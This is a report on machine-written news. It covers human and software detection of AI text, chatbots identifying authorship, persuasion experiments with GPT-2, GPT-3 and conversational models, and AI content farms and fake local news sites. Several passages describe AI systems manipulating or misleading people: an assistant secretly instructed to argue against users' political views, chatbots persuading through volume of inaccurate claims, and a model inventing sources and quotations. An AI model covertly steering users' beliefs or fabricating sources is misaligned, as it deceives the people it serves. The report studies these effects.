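A companion report, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), has similar problems. It concludes that people cannot tell human from machine texts, because the average origin ratings for the two did not differ significantly. But about 98% of the texts were machine-written, so fewer than 50 of the 2,318 reported judgments would have been of human texts, too few to rule out a modest ability. The report also says that each of the 1,054 participants judged at least five texts, which would require at least 5,270 judgments. The general result agrees with the GPT-3 test, but the exact figures from JudgeGPT deserve little weight.

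### Does local knowledge help?

People who know a place well should be better at spotting fake news about it. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, tested this with 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries. Everyone read ten true articles from South African news outlets and ten false versions of them written by GPT-4o, and rated each from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

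The false versions kept most of the original text. One true article reported that a provincial police commissioner had accused senior officials of links to a criminal syndicate. GPT-4o's version added unnamed government insiders who attributed his accusations to a personal vendetta. Nothing in the style shows that this addition is false, so a reader would need to know the story or check it.

Schlippe and colleagues report how far the ratings were from the ideal, which was 5 for a true article and 1 for a false one. The average ratings, converted back to the original scale, were as follows.

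| | True articles | False articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Other participants | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Both groups found the false articles slightly more believable than the true ones. The participants' ratings were 2.06 points from the ideal on average, slightly worse than the 2 points they would have averaged by giving every article a neutral 3.

The table suggests that the South Africans trusted both true and false articles more, a view the researchers partly share. More trust automatically brings the ratings of true articles closer to the ideal and moves those of false articles further away. The researchers correctly conclude that South Africans were better at recognising true news and worse at recognising false news, but this doesn't show that local knowledge helped anyone tell them apart.

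The reasons participants gave for their judgments support the same conclusion. South Africans cited personal knowledge of the topic in 15.5% of both their correct and incorrect judgments. People from other countries relied more on writing quality, but cited it more often when they were wrong. Logical coherence seemed more useful to them, as they cited it in 20.0% of correct judgments and 11.7% of incorrect ones, but it didn't help the South Africans in the same way.

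The study's 89 participants, most aged 18 to 24, were too few and too similar in age for a conclusive result. The study also can't separate the effect of an article's origin from that of its accuracy, because people wrote all the true articles and GPT-4o wrote all the false ones. If readers had rated the false articles lower, the cause could have been either the falsehood or the machine's style.

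### Does training or practice help?

Brief training seems to help very little. Schlippe and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Clark and others in which untrained people did no better than chance at recognising text by GPT-3. Accuracy rose only to about 55% when people were given written guidelines, annotated examples or pairs of human and machine texts to compare.

Professional experience with a kind of writing doesn't seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who read excerpts resembling German theses. They identified 57% of the machine-written excerpts and 64% of the human ones. In another study it covers, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish a model's answers to newspaper readers' mental-health questions from experts' answers.

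Experience with the models may matter more than brief training. Desai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, which found that people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing accurately detect machine-written text. This is plausible, because someone who reads a model's prose every day gets far more practice at recognising it than an experimenter can provide in half an hour. An average reader probably can't recognise machine-written news, but an editor who uses these models daily may do much better.

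The two JudgeGPT reports differ on how closely familiarity with fake news is linked to accuracy. In the report with 504 participants, people more familiar with fake news were more suspicious but barely more accurate. In the other, familiarity was moderately associated with accuracy (a correlation of 0.35, where 1 would be perfect). In both, performance fell in long sessions. In the smaller group, people recognised 71.2% of fake news in their first ten judgments but only 60.9% in judgments 21 to 30. Some people stopped early, and those who continued may have differed from them. Loth and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

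### How detectors work

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. A language model can assign a probability to each word in a finished story, just as it does when writing. If a story begins "The Port Ellery council voted to raise", a model would give "fares" a much higher probability than "eyebrows" as the next word. Machine-written text tends to contain fewer unlikely words than text written by people, so the detector flags text whose words are unusually predictable overall. FastDetectGPT and Binoculars are refinements of this idea.

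Detection software that treats predictable wording as a sign of machine writing could have trouble with routine news, because its stock phrases are predictable whoever wrote them. Binoculars tries to correct for predictable subjects by comparing results from two models.

Other detectors are models trained on many human and machine texts to tell them apart by whatever patterns work, such as word choice, punctuation or the way paragraphs end. Pangram works roughly this way. A trained detector can be very accurate on writing similar to its examples, but a newly released language model may write differently, so developers have to keep updating the detector.

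A watermark requires the model's developer to cooperate. The model slightly favours a secretly chosen set of words as it writes, and software with access to the secret checks whether those words appear more often than expected. This can provide strong evidence that a marked text is machine-written, but the absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since many models don't add one.

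### Error rates on news and other texts

*Echoes of Automation* (2025) tested detectors for false positives on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017, a larger sample than the newspaper audit's 5,029 opinion pieces. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a similar test on 20,100 web pages from a control period, comparing Pangram 4 with an open detector.

| Human-written texts | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
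| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Post articles | Binoculars | 0.04% (about 7) |
| Washington Post articles | GPTZero | 0.12% (about 20) |
| Washington Post articles | FastDetectGPT | 2.97% (about 500) |
| Web pages | Pangram 4 | 0.01% (2) |
| Web pages | Open detector | 7.9% (1,593) |

All three detectors were at least 97% accurate in the newspaper tests, but FastDetectGPT made about 70 times as many mistakes as Binoculars.

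Differences of this size matter because most news is still human-written. Suppose a model wrote 90 of a newspaper's 1,000 articles, and a detector catches 95% of those, or about 86. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 910 human-written articles, that adds about one error. If it wrongly flags 7.9%, that adds about 72, so nearly half of all its flags are wrong, and an editor who used them to discipline reporters would soon punish someone unfairly.

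Small tests can make detectors look perfect. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 machine texts and reports no errors by either. Only 50 of the human texts were news articles. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written news would still have about an 8% chance of making no mistakes on 50 articles.

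Detectors disagree more about real newspaper articles than about test collections. A test collection usually has texts of known origin, while a newspaper also prints stories that a person and a model produced together. Russell and colleagues report that in the newspaper audit, of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, GPTZero classified 108 as human-written. Of 500 that Pangram had labelled human-written, GPTZero flagged only ten as AI-generated.

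Detectors are weakest on texts written jointly by people and language models. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI", but counting "mixed" labels as well produced far more false positives. A "mixed" label on a news story is therefore weaker evidence of AI use than an "AI" label, although error rates may differ between essays and news.

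Detection also depends on language. In the study of web pages, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the machine-written texts in a non-English test collection, and the open detector caught 36%. A count of machine-written news in languages other than English could easily be too low, even if almost every flag were correct. People who try to evade detection can also lower detection rates, so the lack of a flag does not prove that a person wrote the text.

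### Asking a language model who wrote a story

Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it whether a text is machine-written, though the answers used to be close to useless. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models with the same prompt. GPT-4o, from August 2024, scored 55% on average at judging whether a human or a machine wrote a text, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 94%. Of 9,687 human-written English documents, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one as machine-written, and the specialised detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none.

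Models are worse at detecting machine writing when a model has only rewritten a person's work. In a smaller sample of texts with human ideas and machine prose, the leading commercial models detected the machine's involvement about 77% to 81% of the time. Some of these texts had only light edits, which makes detection harder and the correct answer more debatable. Such texts are common in journalism, where a reporter may gather the facts and have a model polish the draft.

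Many of the test documents were already public, so the models might have seen them in training. Desai and colleagues therefore added 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from November 10 and 11, 2026. Pangram 4.1 labelled 188 of them as AI-written and 812 as human-written, and the researchers compared other models' answers with those labels. These are the results for four of the five models.

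| Model | Also flagged, of Pangram's 188 AI articles | Flagged, of Pangram's 812 human articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 78.2% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.0% | 20.6% |

The table measures agreement with Pangram, because nobody established who wrote the articles. Gemini 4 Carbon disagreed with Pangram about 41 of the 188, which may be machine-written articles that Gemini missed, human-written ones that Pangram wrongly flagged, or a mix of the two. Both caught about 97% of fully machine-written texts when tested on documents of known origin, so the larger gap here suggests that fresh news is harder to classify. Desai and colleagues point out that newer models with unfamiliar styles might have written some of it. One member of the team works for Pangram Labs, though that does not explain why the other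 models disagreed with one another.

The 188 flagged articles are not an estimate of the share of American news that language models wrote that week. The researchers do not say how they chose the articles for this check, and none of the articles is labelled "mixed", although Pangram gave that label to about one article in 25 in the newspaper audit. A random sample of a thousand would almost certainly have included some, so the researchers probably either removed them or sorted them into the other two groups.

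### Identifying the model behind a story

Some models can also identify which company's model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It cited habits that an editor could also look for, such as Gemini's tendency to invent named sources and quotations in news articles.

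For models from the other eight companies, the figure was only 35%. It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, to Claude. This seriously limits its use in investigating propaganda, since propagandists have good reason to use open models. An investigator who relied on style alone could blame the wrong company.

Even a perfect detector would be a poor filter for disinformation. A platform that blocked every machine-written story would remove accurate weather forecasts and leave up a human propagandist's false story about Port Ellery. Readers may make a similar mistake when they see a label. *AI disclosure dilemma*, from the Darden School of Business, describes experiments with more than 4,000 people in which the label "AI-generated" lowered trust in both true and false stories.

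## Whether machine-written news changes what readers believe

Many people who read a machine-written propaganda article agree with its main claim when surveyed immediately afterwards. There is much less evidence that such articles change settled political opinions. The largest recent effects come from conversations with chatbots, which differ from news articles in important ways.

### GPT-2 and the North Korean ship

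Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate*, ran three online survey experiments in 2019 with about 3,600 people in total. They used three sizes of GPT-2, with roughly 350 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

Researchers first tested whether readers found GPT-2's stories credible. They gave the model the first one or two sentences of a New York Times report on North Korea's reaction to the American seizure of one of its cargo ships, and discarded the weakest results. Each participant read either the Times story or a generated one and rated its credibility on a four-point scale. Participants rated stories by the smallest of the three GPT-2 models much less credible than the original. They rated stories by the two larger models about as credible as the original, and in one case more credible.

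The larger models' stories contained some far-fetched details. In one, North Korea retaliated by seizing an American military aircraft and a cargo plane, and another switched partway through to a different ship. Kreps and McCain write in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that readers can spot factual or grammatical errors in such a story and still conclude it is authentic.

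Every GPT-2 version opened with real sentences from the Times, which probably improved its ratings. In Al Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*, Kreps and McCain argue that a propagandist would work in much the same way, writing the opening, which contains the lie, and having the model write the rest, which only has to look plausible. Starting with human text is therefore realistic, but it means that the ratings partly reflect human writing.

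To study partisanship, Kreps and colleagues next gave 1,506 people one of nine texts about migrants heading for the American border. Three were real stories from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News. Three were GPT-2's continuations of their opening sentences, and three were the same continuations shown under a warning. The texts carried no outlet labels, but Democrats found the Huffington Post story most credible and Republicans preferred the Fox one. A slanted story may therefore seem more credible to the side it favours, whether a person or a model wrote it.

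None of the stories changed people's views on how much immigration there should be or on building a border wall, but three limitations weaken this finding. Each of the nine groups had only about 167 people, so a difference of less than about 11 percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The study also had no group that read nothing, so the researchers could only compare readers of different stories with one another. Finally, the GPT-2 texts were poor, even though two people had picked the best of 20 for each outlet. The text based on the Associated Press story, for example, ended by bringing in the president of Ukraine.

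In the last experiment, 609 people each read a story that nobody had selected. The only cleanup was by a short program that removed leftovers such as newsletter sign-ups. The smallest model's stories again got far worse credibility ratings, but the ratings for the two larger models were almost identical, even though one had 774 million parameters and the other had about twice as many.

Model size may still matter a little for persuasion. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study of 19 models in which each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to a chatbot's persuasive effect. At that rate, doubling computing power would add about half a point, too small an effect for an experiment with 609 people to detect.

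### Real propaganda and GPT-3's versions

A better test of persuasion compares machine-written propaganda with propaganda from real campaigns and with no article. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison using six English-language articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Iran or Russia. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border, and another that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

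For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences stating the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other topics as style examples. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, 18 in all. The researchers discarded articles only if they were too long or too short.

In December 2021, researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person said how much they agreed with the main claims of four articles they had not read, then read articles on two other subjects and said how much they agreed with the main claims of those. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

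| What people had read on the subject | Agreed with the claim |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's best article on each subject, from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3's unselected articles, which took almost no human work, raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about five-sixths of the 23.0-point increase from the real propaganda.

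Light editing narrowed the gap between the generated articles and the real propaganda. After someone read all 18 articles and removed two that never made the intended claim, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. There was also an edited prompt, which imitated the help of a fluent English speaker by stating the claim plainly and correcting the typing and grammatical errors in the example articles, which came from the original propaganda.

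The 52.7% figure is less reliable. The researchers calculated it using only the article on each subject that had done best with the survey's own respondents. The highest of three scores will usually be a bit too high, because it is partly the result of luck. A propagandist would also have to choose an article before knowing how readers would respond, though one who could test articles on a small audience first might come close to that figure.

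Goldstein and colleagues found large effects and Kreps and colleagues found none, partly because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. Most people have never thought about whether Saudi Arabia is paying for a wall in Texas, so it is natural for them to agree that it is when a survey asks a minute after they read an article saying so. Opinions on how many immigrants the country should admit rest on years of news, conversation and party loyalty, and one article is unlikely to change them. Similarly, a false story about Port Ellery could convince many residents that their bus fares were paying for city hall but change few votes at the next council election.

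People also don't seem to need to trust an article much to accept its claim. Only 38.7% of respondents found the real propaganda trustworthy, and a similar or larger share found GPT-3's articles trustworthy. The effects were fairly similar across age groups, parties and levels of news consumption.

Goldstein and colleagues suggest that their figures may understate the danger, since newer models write better and a propagandist can publish many articles instead of one. Both points are reasonable, but the researchers also made sure that people in the survey read the article, which would tend to make its effect larger than if it were published on a website.

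### Talking with a model

Unlike an article, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot can respond to what a person thinks. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven recent models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well chatbots and skilled people persuade others. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Some talked with a model or a person trying to persuade them, while a control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

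The models moved opinion by about 14 points more than the control conversation. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3, although they had chosen the issues, had been paid to research them and could earn bonuses for doing well. After spending eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7.

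The models were more persuasive than the debaters mainly because they wrote more. They averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

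The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were wrong. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports a similar problem in earlier work, where the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with a model gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The conversations therefore affected what people did, though the sums were small.

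Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

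The back-and-forth of a conversation may not add much to a chatbot's persuasiveness. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that interacting with an AI persuaded people much more than a single generic message did. Conversations may have an advantage over articles partly because people read far more argument in them. Six chatbot replies of 294 words each total nearly 1,800 words, while the propaganda articles in Goldstein and colleagues' experiment were at most 308 words long. A long article might persuade people almost as well if they read all of it, but they often don't.

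### One conversation and eight weeks of hints

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After a month, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some participants' opinions of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants kept an ordinary assistant for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

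| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Plausible range for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words in a conversation that mentioned it | 212 words |

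The 21 points can't be compared directly with the 14 in the British experiments because the two studies counted differently. Velez and colleagues treated the question as a vote, so someone who moved from neutral to slightly in favour counted as a whole new supporter. On the five-point scale, the average person moved 0.49 steps, or about 12% of the distance from one end to the other, which is close to the British result.

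The covert effort failed partly because it rarely reached people. The assistant mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Velez and colleagues had chosen a subject that could come up in any discussion of jobs or money, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% of the group still had not seen it mentioned.

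The people the assistant did try to persuade didn't change their views much either. The estimated effect on them was about 0.09 points on the five-point scale, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is a much weaker argument than a conversation devoted to the subject. Some of the remark's effect may also have faded before the final survey, whereas people in the open conversation answered immediately afterwards.

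The 21-point result comes from a paid survey in which a chatbot argued directly against each person's opinion and could answer objections. A newspaper article can't respond to individual readers this way, and many of its readers will already agree with it, so the result doesn't show how much an article would change beliefs.

The 1-point result doesn't transfer to news either, because it combines the small effect of a hint with the small chance of receiving one, and both would be different. An article about Port Ellery's bus fares exposes everyone who opens it to the subject and can cover it in several hundred words. But nobody has to open the article, whereas the assistant's users were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

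### Headlines rewritten for the other side

A language model can also rewrite partisan news so that opponents are more willing to consider it. To test this, Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster, each with a one-sentence description. They chose the ten that conservatives trusted least from a set of 20.

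In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotional words with milder ones. One headline called an executive order "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act". The model changed "attack" to "criticism" and "a license to discriminate" to "a permission to discriminate". The 176 conservative participants trusted the reworded versions no more than the originals and found them no less biased.

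In the second experiment, the model could rephrase the whole headline in a style that conservatives would find more natural. The executive order was now described only as "viewed as permitting" discrimination. This time conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 on a seven-point scale. They also saw less bias against their side, found the headlines more complete, and were more open to the opinion expressed. Liberals also trusted the new versions slightly more.

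This fits the two true stories about the Port Ellery vote, where changing "hike" to "rise" would leave the hostile version hostile.

The improvement was small, and some of it may have come from changing what the headlines said. When another group of conservatives compared the old and new versions, they reported a changed factual claim in 38.1% of their judgments, although the researchers had told the model to keep the facts. Changing "is a license to discriminate" to "viewed as permitting discrimination", for example, turns the writer's own accusation into a report of what others think. A columnist could fairly object to having her argument weakened in this way.

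Feroz and Kunst also tested only ten headlines from one outlet, all of them for opinion pieces, and nobody read a full article. They measured trust, perceived bias and openness, which are related to hostility between the parties but distinct from it. Their results are promising, but they are far from showing that reframing would make political news less divisive. Propagandists could use the same method to make a slanted claim more acceptable to people who would normally distrust it.

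The researchers also asked six language models to imitate the participants. In the word-swapping experiment, all six predicted clear improvements that real conservatives didn't show. An editor who tests a rewrite only on simulated readers may therefore wrongly conclude that it works.

### What a label changes

Labeling a story as machine-written seems to affect whether readers trust it more than whether it persuades them. The Darden School found that true stories lose trust too. Suppose 70% of readers trust a true story about the Port Ellery vote, 40% trust a false one, and a label lowers both figures by ten points. Fewer readers would believe the false story, but they would be no better at telling it from the true one, and the true story would lose a seventh of the readers who trusted it.

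Kreps and colleagues tested a much stronger warning, which said that the article might contain false or misleading information, possibly meant to make readers angry. The warning mentioned AI-generated content only at the end of a list that also included doctored images. Both Republicans and Democrats found the text based on the Huffington Post story less credible with the warning. Kreps and colleagues report that Republicans were especially ready to accept that somebody had manipulated it. Democrats' opinion of the Fox-based text didn't change, because they already hardly believed it.

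The warning raised the possibility of deceit, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a label that only identifies the author as a machine. No real story carried the warning either, so the experiment can't show how much it would have damaged an accurate report.

Labels look even less useful against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes two studies in which participants knew they were talking with an AI and it still changed their minds. Readers who learn that a machine wrote an argument still don't know whether it is right, and they may remember the argument after forgetting the label.

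Telling readers about a writer's purpose might work better than telling them that the writer used a language model. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, which found that language models persuade people less when those people think the models are politically biased. The equivalent for a propaganda site would be a notice naming the government that pays for it. This would also keep honest newspapers from losing trust for publishing machine-written items such as weather forecasts, but someone would first have to identify the government behind the propaganda site.

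People may also come to trust AI more as they get used to it. During the first month of the assistant experiment, before any covert persuasion, users' average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Later, users of the covertly persuasive version found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, but trusted it about as much as other users trusted theirs. So measured trust in AI news could easily change within a few years, and it is a poor guide to whether readers would notice an attempt to influence them.

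### What people do outside a survey

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A survey experiment handles the first step by showing participants the article, so its result applies only to people who read it.

Suppose Port Ellery has 100,000 adults and a fake news site publishes the false story about city hall. If 2% of them read it and it works as well as GPT-3's articles did, about 380 more people will believe that the fares are paying for the renovation. That is 0.38% of the city, compared with 19% of the people in the survey. If the effect then fades as much as the chatbots' did in Britain, fewer than 60 of them will still believe it because of the article the following year. The 2% is invented, and the real share could be far higher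 or lower, so surveys alone can't show how much harm such a site does.

The people who choose to read the story will also differ from a survey sample. Many will already dislike the council, so the story can change fewer minds, but it could still make them angrier or more certain. Kreps and McCain point out that Russia's Internet Research Agency was trying to deepen existing opinions in 2016 rather than change them, and a survey that only counts how many people switch sides would miss this effect.

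A survey usually leaves out competing sources too. A resident who reads that the fares are paying for city hall may hear the opposite from a bus driver, a neighbour or the local paper. The budget makes that claim easy to correct, but an invented story about a secret meeting would be harder to refute. Other sources can also make things worse, since ten websites repeating the same claim may look like ten independent reports. Goldstein and colleagues recommend testing how propaganda from several sources affects people, which their experiment didn't do.

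A source's reputation may also affect whether readers believe a story. Participants in the GPT-2 experiments judged stories without an outlet's label and could only guess at the politics from the text. Outside a survey, readers may recognise a newspaper they have trusted for years or hesitate over an unfamiliar website. This should usually limit the influence of new propaganda sites, unless they look like local newspapers.

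## Websites that publish machine-written text as news

Thousands of websites publish machine-written text as news. AI content farms are sites that publish large amounts of it, usually for advertising income. Fake local news sites look like independent local outlets but serve a hidden political sponsor. Critics often call them "pink slime", after a filler made from beef trimmings. Other sites are run for governments that want to influence people in other countries. Not all fake sites use machine-written text, and people wrote the stories on some of the best-known fake local sites.

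### Sites that want advertising money

A content farm earns a little money each time someone opens a page with an ad. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues at NewsGuard, reports that automated systems often place these ads without regard to the quality of the site. NewsGuard rates news websites and sells its data to advertisers, among others. In October 2025, a content farm called News 24 falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl. NewsGuard (2026) found ads for AT&T, Expedia and other large companies on the story.

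The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach, who writes for the news site Next, has tracked French-language content farms since early 2024. Most of their operators specialise in search engine optimisation, which means making web pages rank highly in search results. According to Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*, they make money by publishing links that raise other sites' rankings, and by getting articles into Google Discover, a feed of recommended stories, and collecting advertising income from the readers it sends. Manach told Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, that two operators made more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site.

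Many of these farms take their news from real outlets. A model translates an article from Politico, for example, or paraphrases one by a French reporter so that it won't count as duplicate content. More than 40 French media outlets took legal action against one site that plagiarised about 6,000 articles a day. The copied story may be accurate, but the model can add mistakes or invent a better headline. Manach has seen one operator publish thousands of articles a day, some of which falsely accused hypermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat.

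An operator can also buy a news site that already has a reputation. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and turned them into AI content mills. The company stopped publishing in September 2026, at least temporarily, after their publication, Futurism, investigated it.

### How routine news makes a site look real

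Suppose somebody sets up a fake newspaper called the Port Ellery Ledger. Its front page has tomorrow's forecast, Saturday's football score, the cheapest petrol in the county and a false story that the bus fares are paying for city hall. A resident who checks the score will find it correct, and may then be more willing to believe the city hall story. A language model can write all of these items, and enough others to make the paper look active.

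Routine items serve a different purpose for each kind of owner. A content farm can run an ad beside every forecast, so it may not need political stories. A political sponsor uses the forecasts mainly to surround its own stories with ordinary news. A foreign government uses them to help hide that nobody on the staff has ever been to Port Ellery.

In 2022, Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* exposed a network that did all this with human writers. It had at least 51 sites in ten states, with names such as the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald. Each site mixed stories heavily slanted in favour of Democratic candidates with local news from other sources and short pieces on sports teams and attractions. The sites listed a company called Local Report as their owner. Their mastheads also mentioned the American Independent, an outlet launched by the Democratic operative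 David Brock, and six of its writers had each contributed to most or all of the sites. Both organisations said they were providing fact-based local news.

The network hardly promoted its own stories, but Democratic campaigns could share them as if an independent newspaper had written them. In September 2022 one of the sites used a Georgia reporter's work on the state's abortion ban to insinuate that Governor Brian Kemp could order investigations into violations. Kemp's opponent, Stacey Abrams, shared the story the same day but later deleted her post and linked to the reporter's original article.

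Conservatives have used the method on a larger scale. Metric Media says it has more than 1,300 local sites across the United States. One is North Boston News, named after a place that does not exist. GBH, a Boston broadcaster, found several stories on the site's front page about the cheapest petrol in Essex County, and bylines that were probably invented, such as N.C. Dean and U.C. Blocker. A related site ran a bundle of stories on petrol prices and school enrolment. A template system could easily have produced these stories, and GBH reports no test of whether a language model wrote them. Researchers link Metric Media to Brian Timpone. Before machine-written text was cheap, his earlier company used low-paid writers in the Philippines to cover American towns under false names.

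More recent sites have appeared on both the political right and left. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes the California Courier, whose stories largely fit a conservative view. One anonymous article cited "confidential sources" against a "left-wing educator" seeking a post with a school district. Columbia Journalism Review's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) describes a site that promoted Democratic candidates. Its operators had asked for the exemption that campaign finance rules give news media, so looking like a newspaper can have a legal benefit.

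Pro-Russian operators have copied this format. The South China Morning Post reported that in 2024 a network of dozens of sites posing as local news outlets spread the false claim that the Democratic Party was behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump that July. The sites belonged to John Mark Dougan, an American who had fled to Russia while facing criminal charges in Florida. By March 2026, NewsGuard had linked 358 AI content farms to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites look like local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

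A site's stories can benefit others, whatever its motive. The content farm CitizenWatchReport falsely claimed that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. This gave Russian state media an apparently American source that they didn't have to set up themselves. They repeated the claim, and it then spread to large social media accounts in the United States.

### What the different counts include

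Three recent figures are often quoted as measures of the same problem, but they count different things.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | How |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, reported in July 2026 | 3,749 | AI content farms in 16 languages | A detector, followed by human review |
| Manach, July 2026 | More than 15,000 | French-language news sites with AI-generated content | One journalist's checks of authors, owners and advertising accounts |
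| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, August 2026 | About 24% | Web pages of any kind with text that AI wrote or edited | A random sample, with corrections for detector errors |

NewsGuard includes a site if AI produces a substantial part of its content, there is little human oversight, readers could take the text for human journalism, and the site doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI. When it announced a new detection system in March 2026, however, the company left out the condition about oversight. This could change whether it includes a site where one editor approves dozens of machine-written stories a day.

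NewsGuard's methods have also changed. For its first count, in spring 2023, analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *The rise of AI-generated news websites*). They found 49 sites, presumably ones whose owners hadn't removed such phrases. The total was 1,121 in November 2024 (O'Connor, 2024, *Watch Out*). By March 2026 it had reached 3,006, and NewsGuard was using Pangram's detector, with analysts removing false positives. The number of sites has surely grown, but some of the increase probably comes from better ways of finding them.

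In March, NewsGuard said its total was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. The July figure is only 743 higher than March's, or about 186 more a month. Either the growth had slowed or the July figure was several weeks old. The March total included the 358 sites linked to Storm-1516, so about 12% of the "content farms" were Russian propaganda.

Manach doesn't use detectors, because he thinks they make too many mistakes. He checks how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether the author exists, who owns the web address, and which other sites use the same advertising account. He also looks for formatting typical of chatbots. This is slow, but one shared advertising account can lead him to a whole network. His list grew from about 75 sites in May 2024 to 1,000 in February 2025 and more than 15,000 in July 2026.

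Manach says fewer than 300 operators launched more than three-quarters of these sites. About 100 operators manage networks of more than 20 sites, and the largest networks have more than 10,000. If the list includes a network that large, one operator runs most of the sites on it.

Manach's French list is four times as long as NewsGuard's list for all 16 languages, which include French. The difference may reflect how long he has searched rather than an unusual number of content farms in France. Manach, a journalist, has spent more than two years looking for these sites, and an equally persistent search in another language might turn up thousands more. His definition is also broader, since he includes sites that AI has generated only in part.

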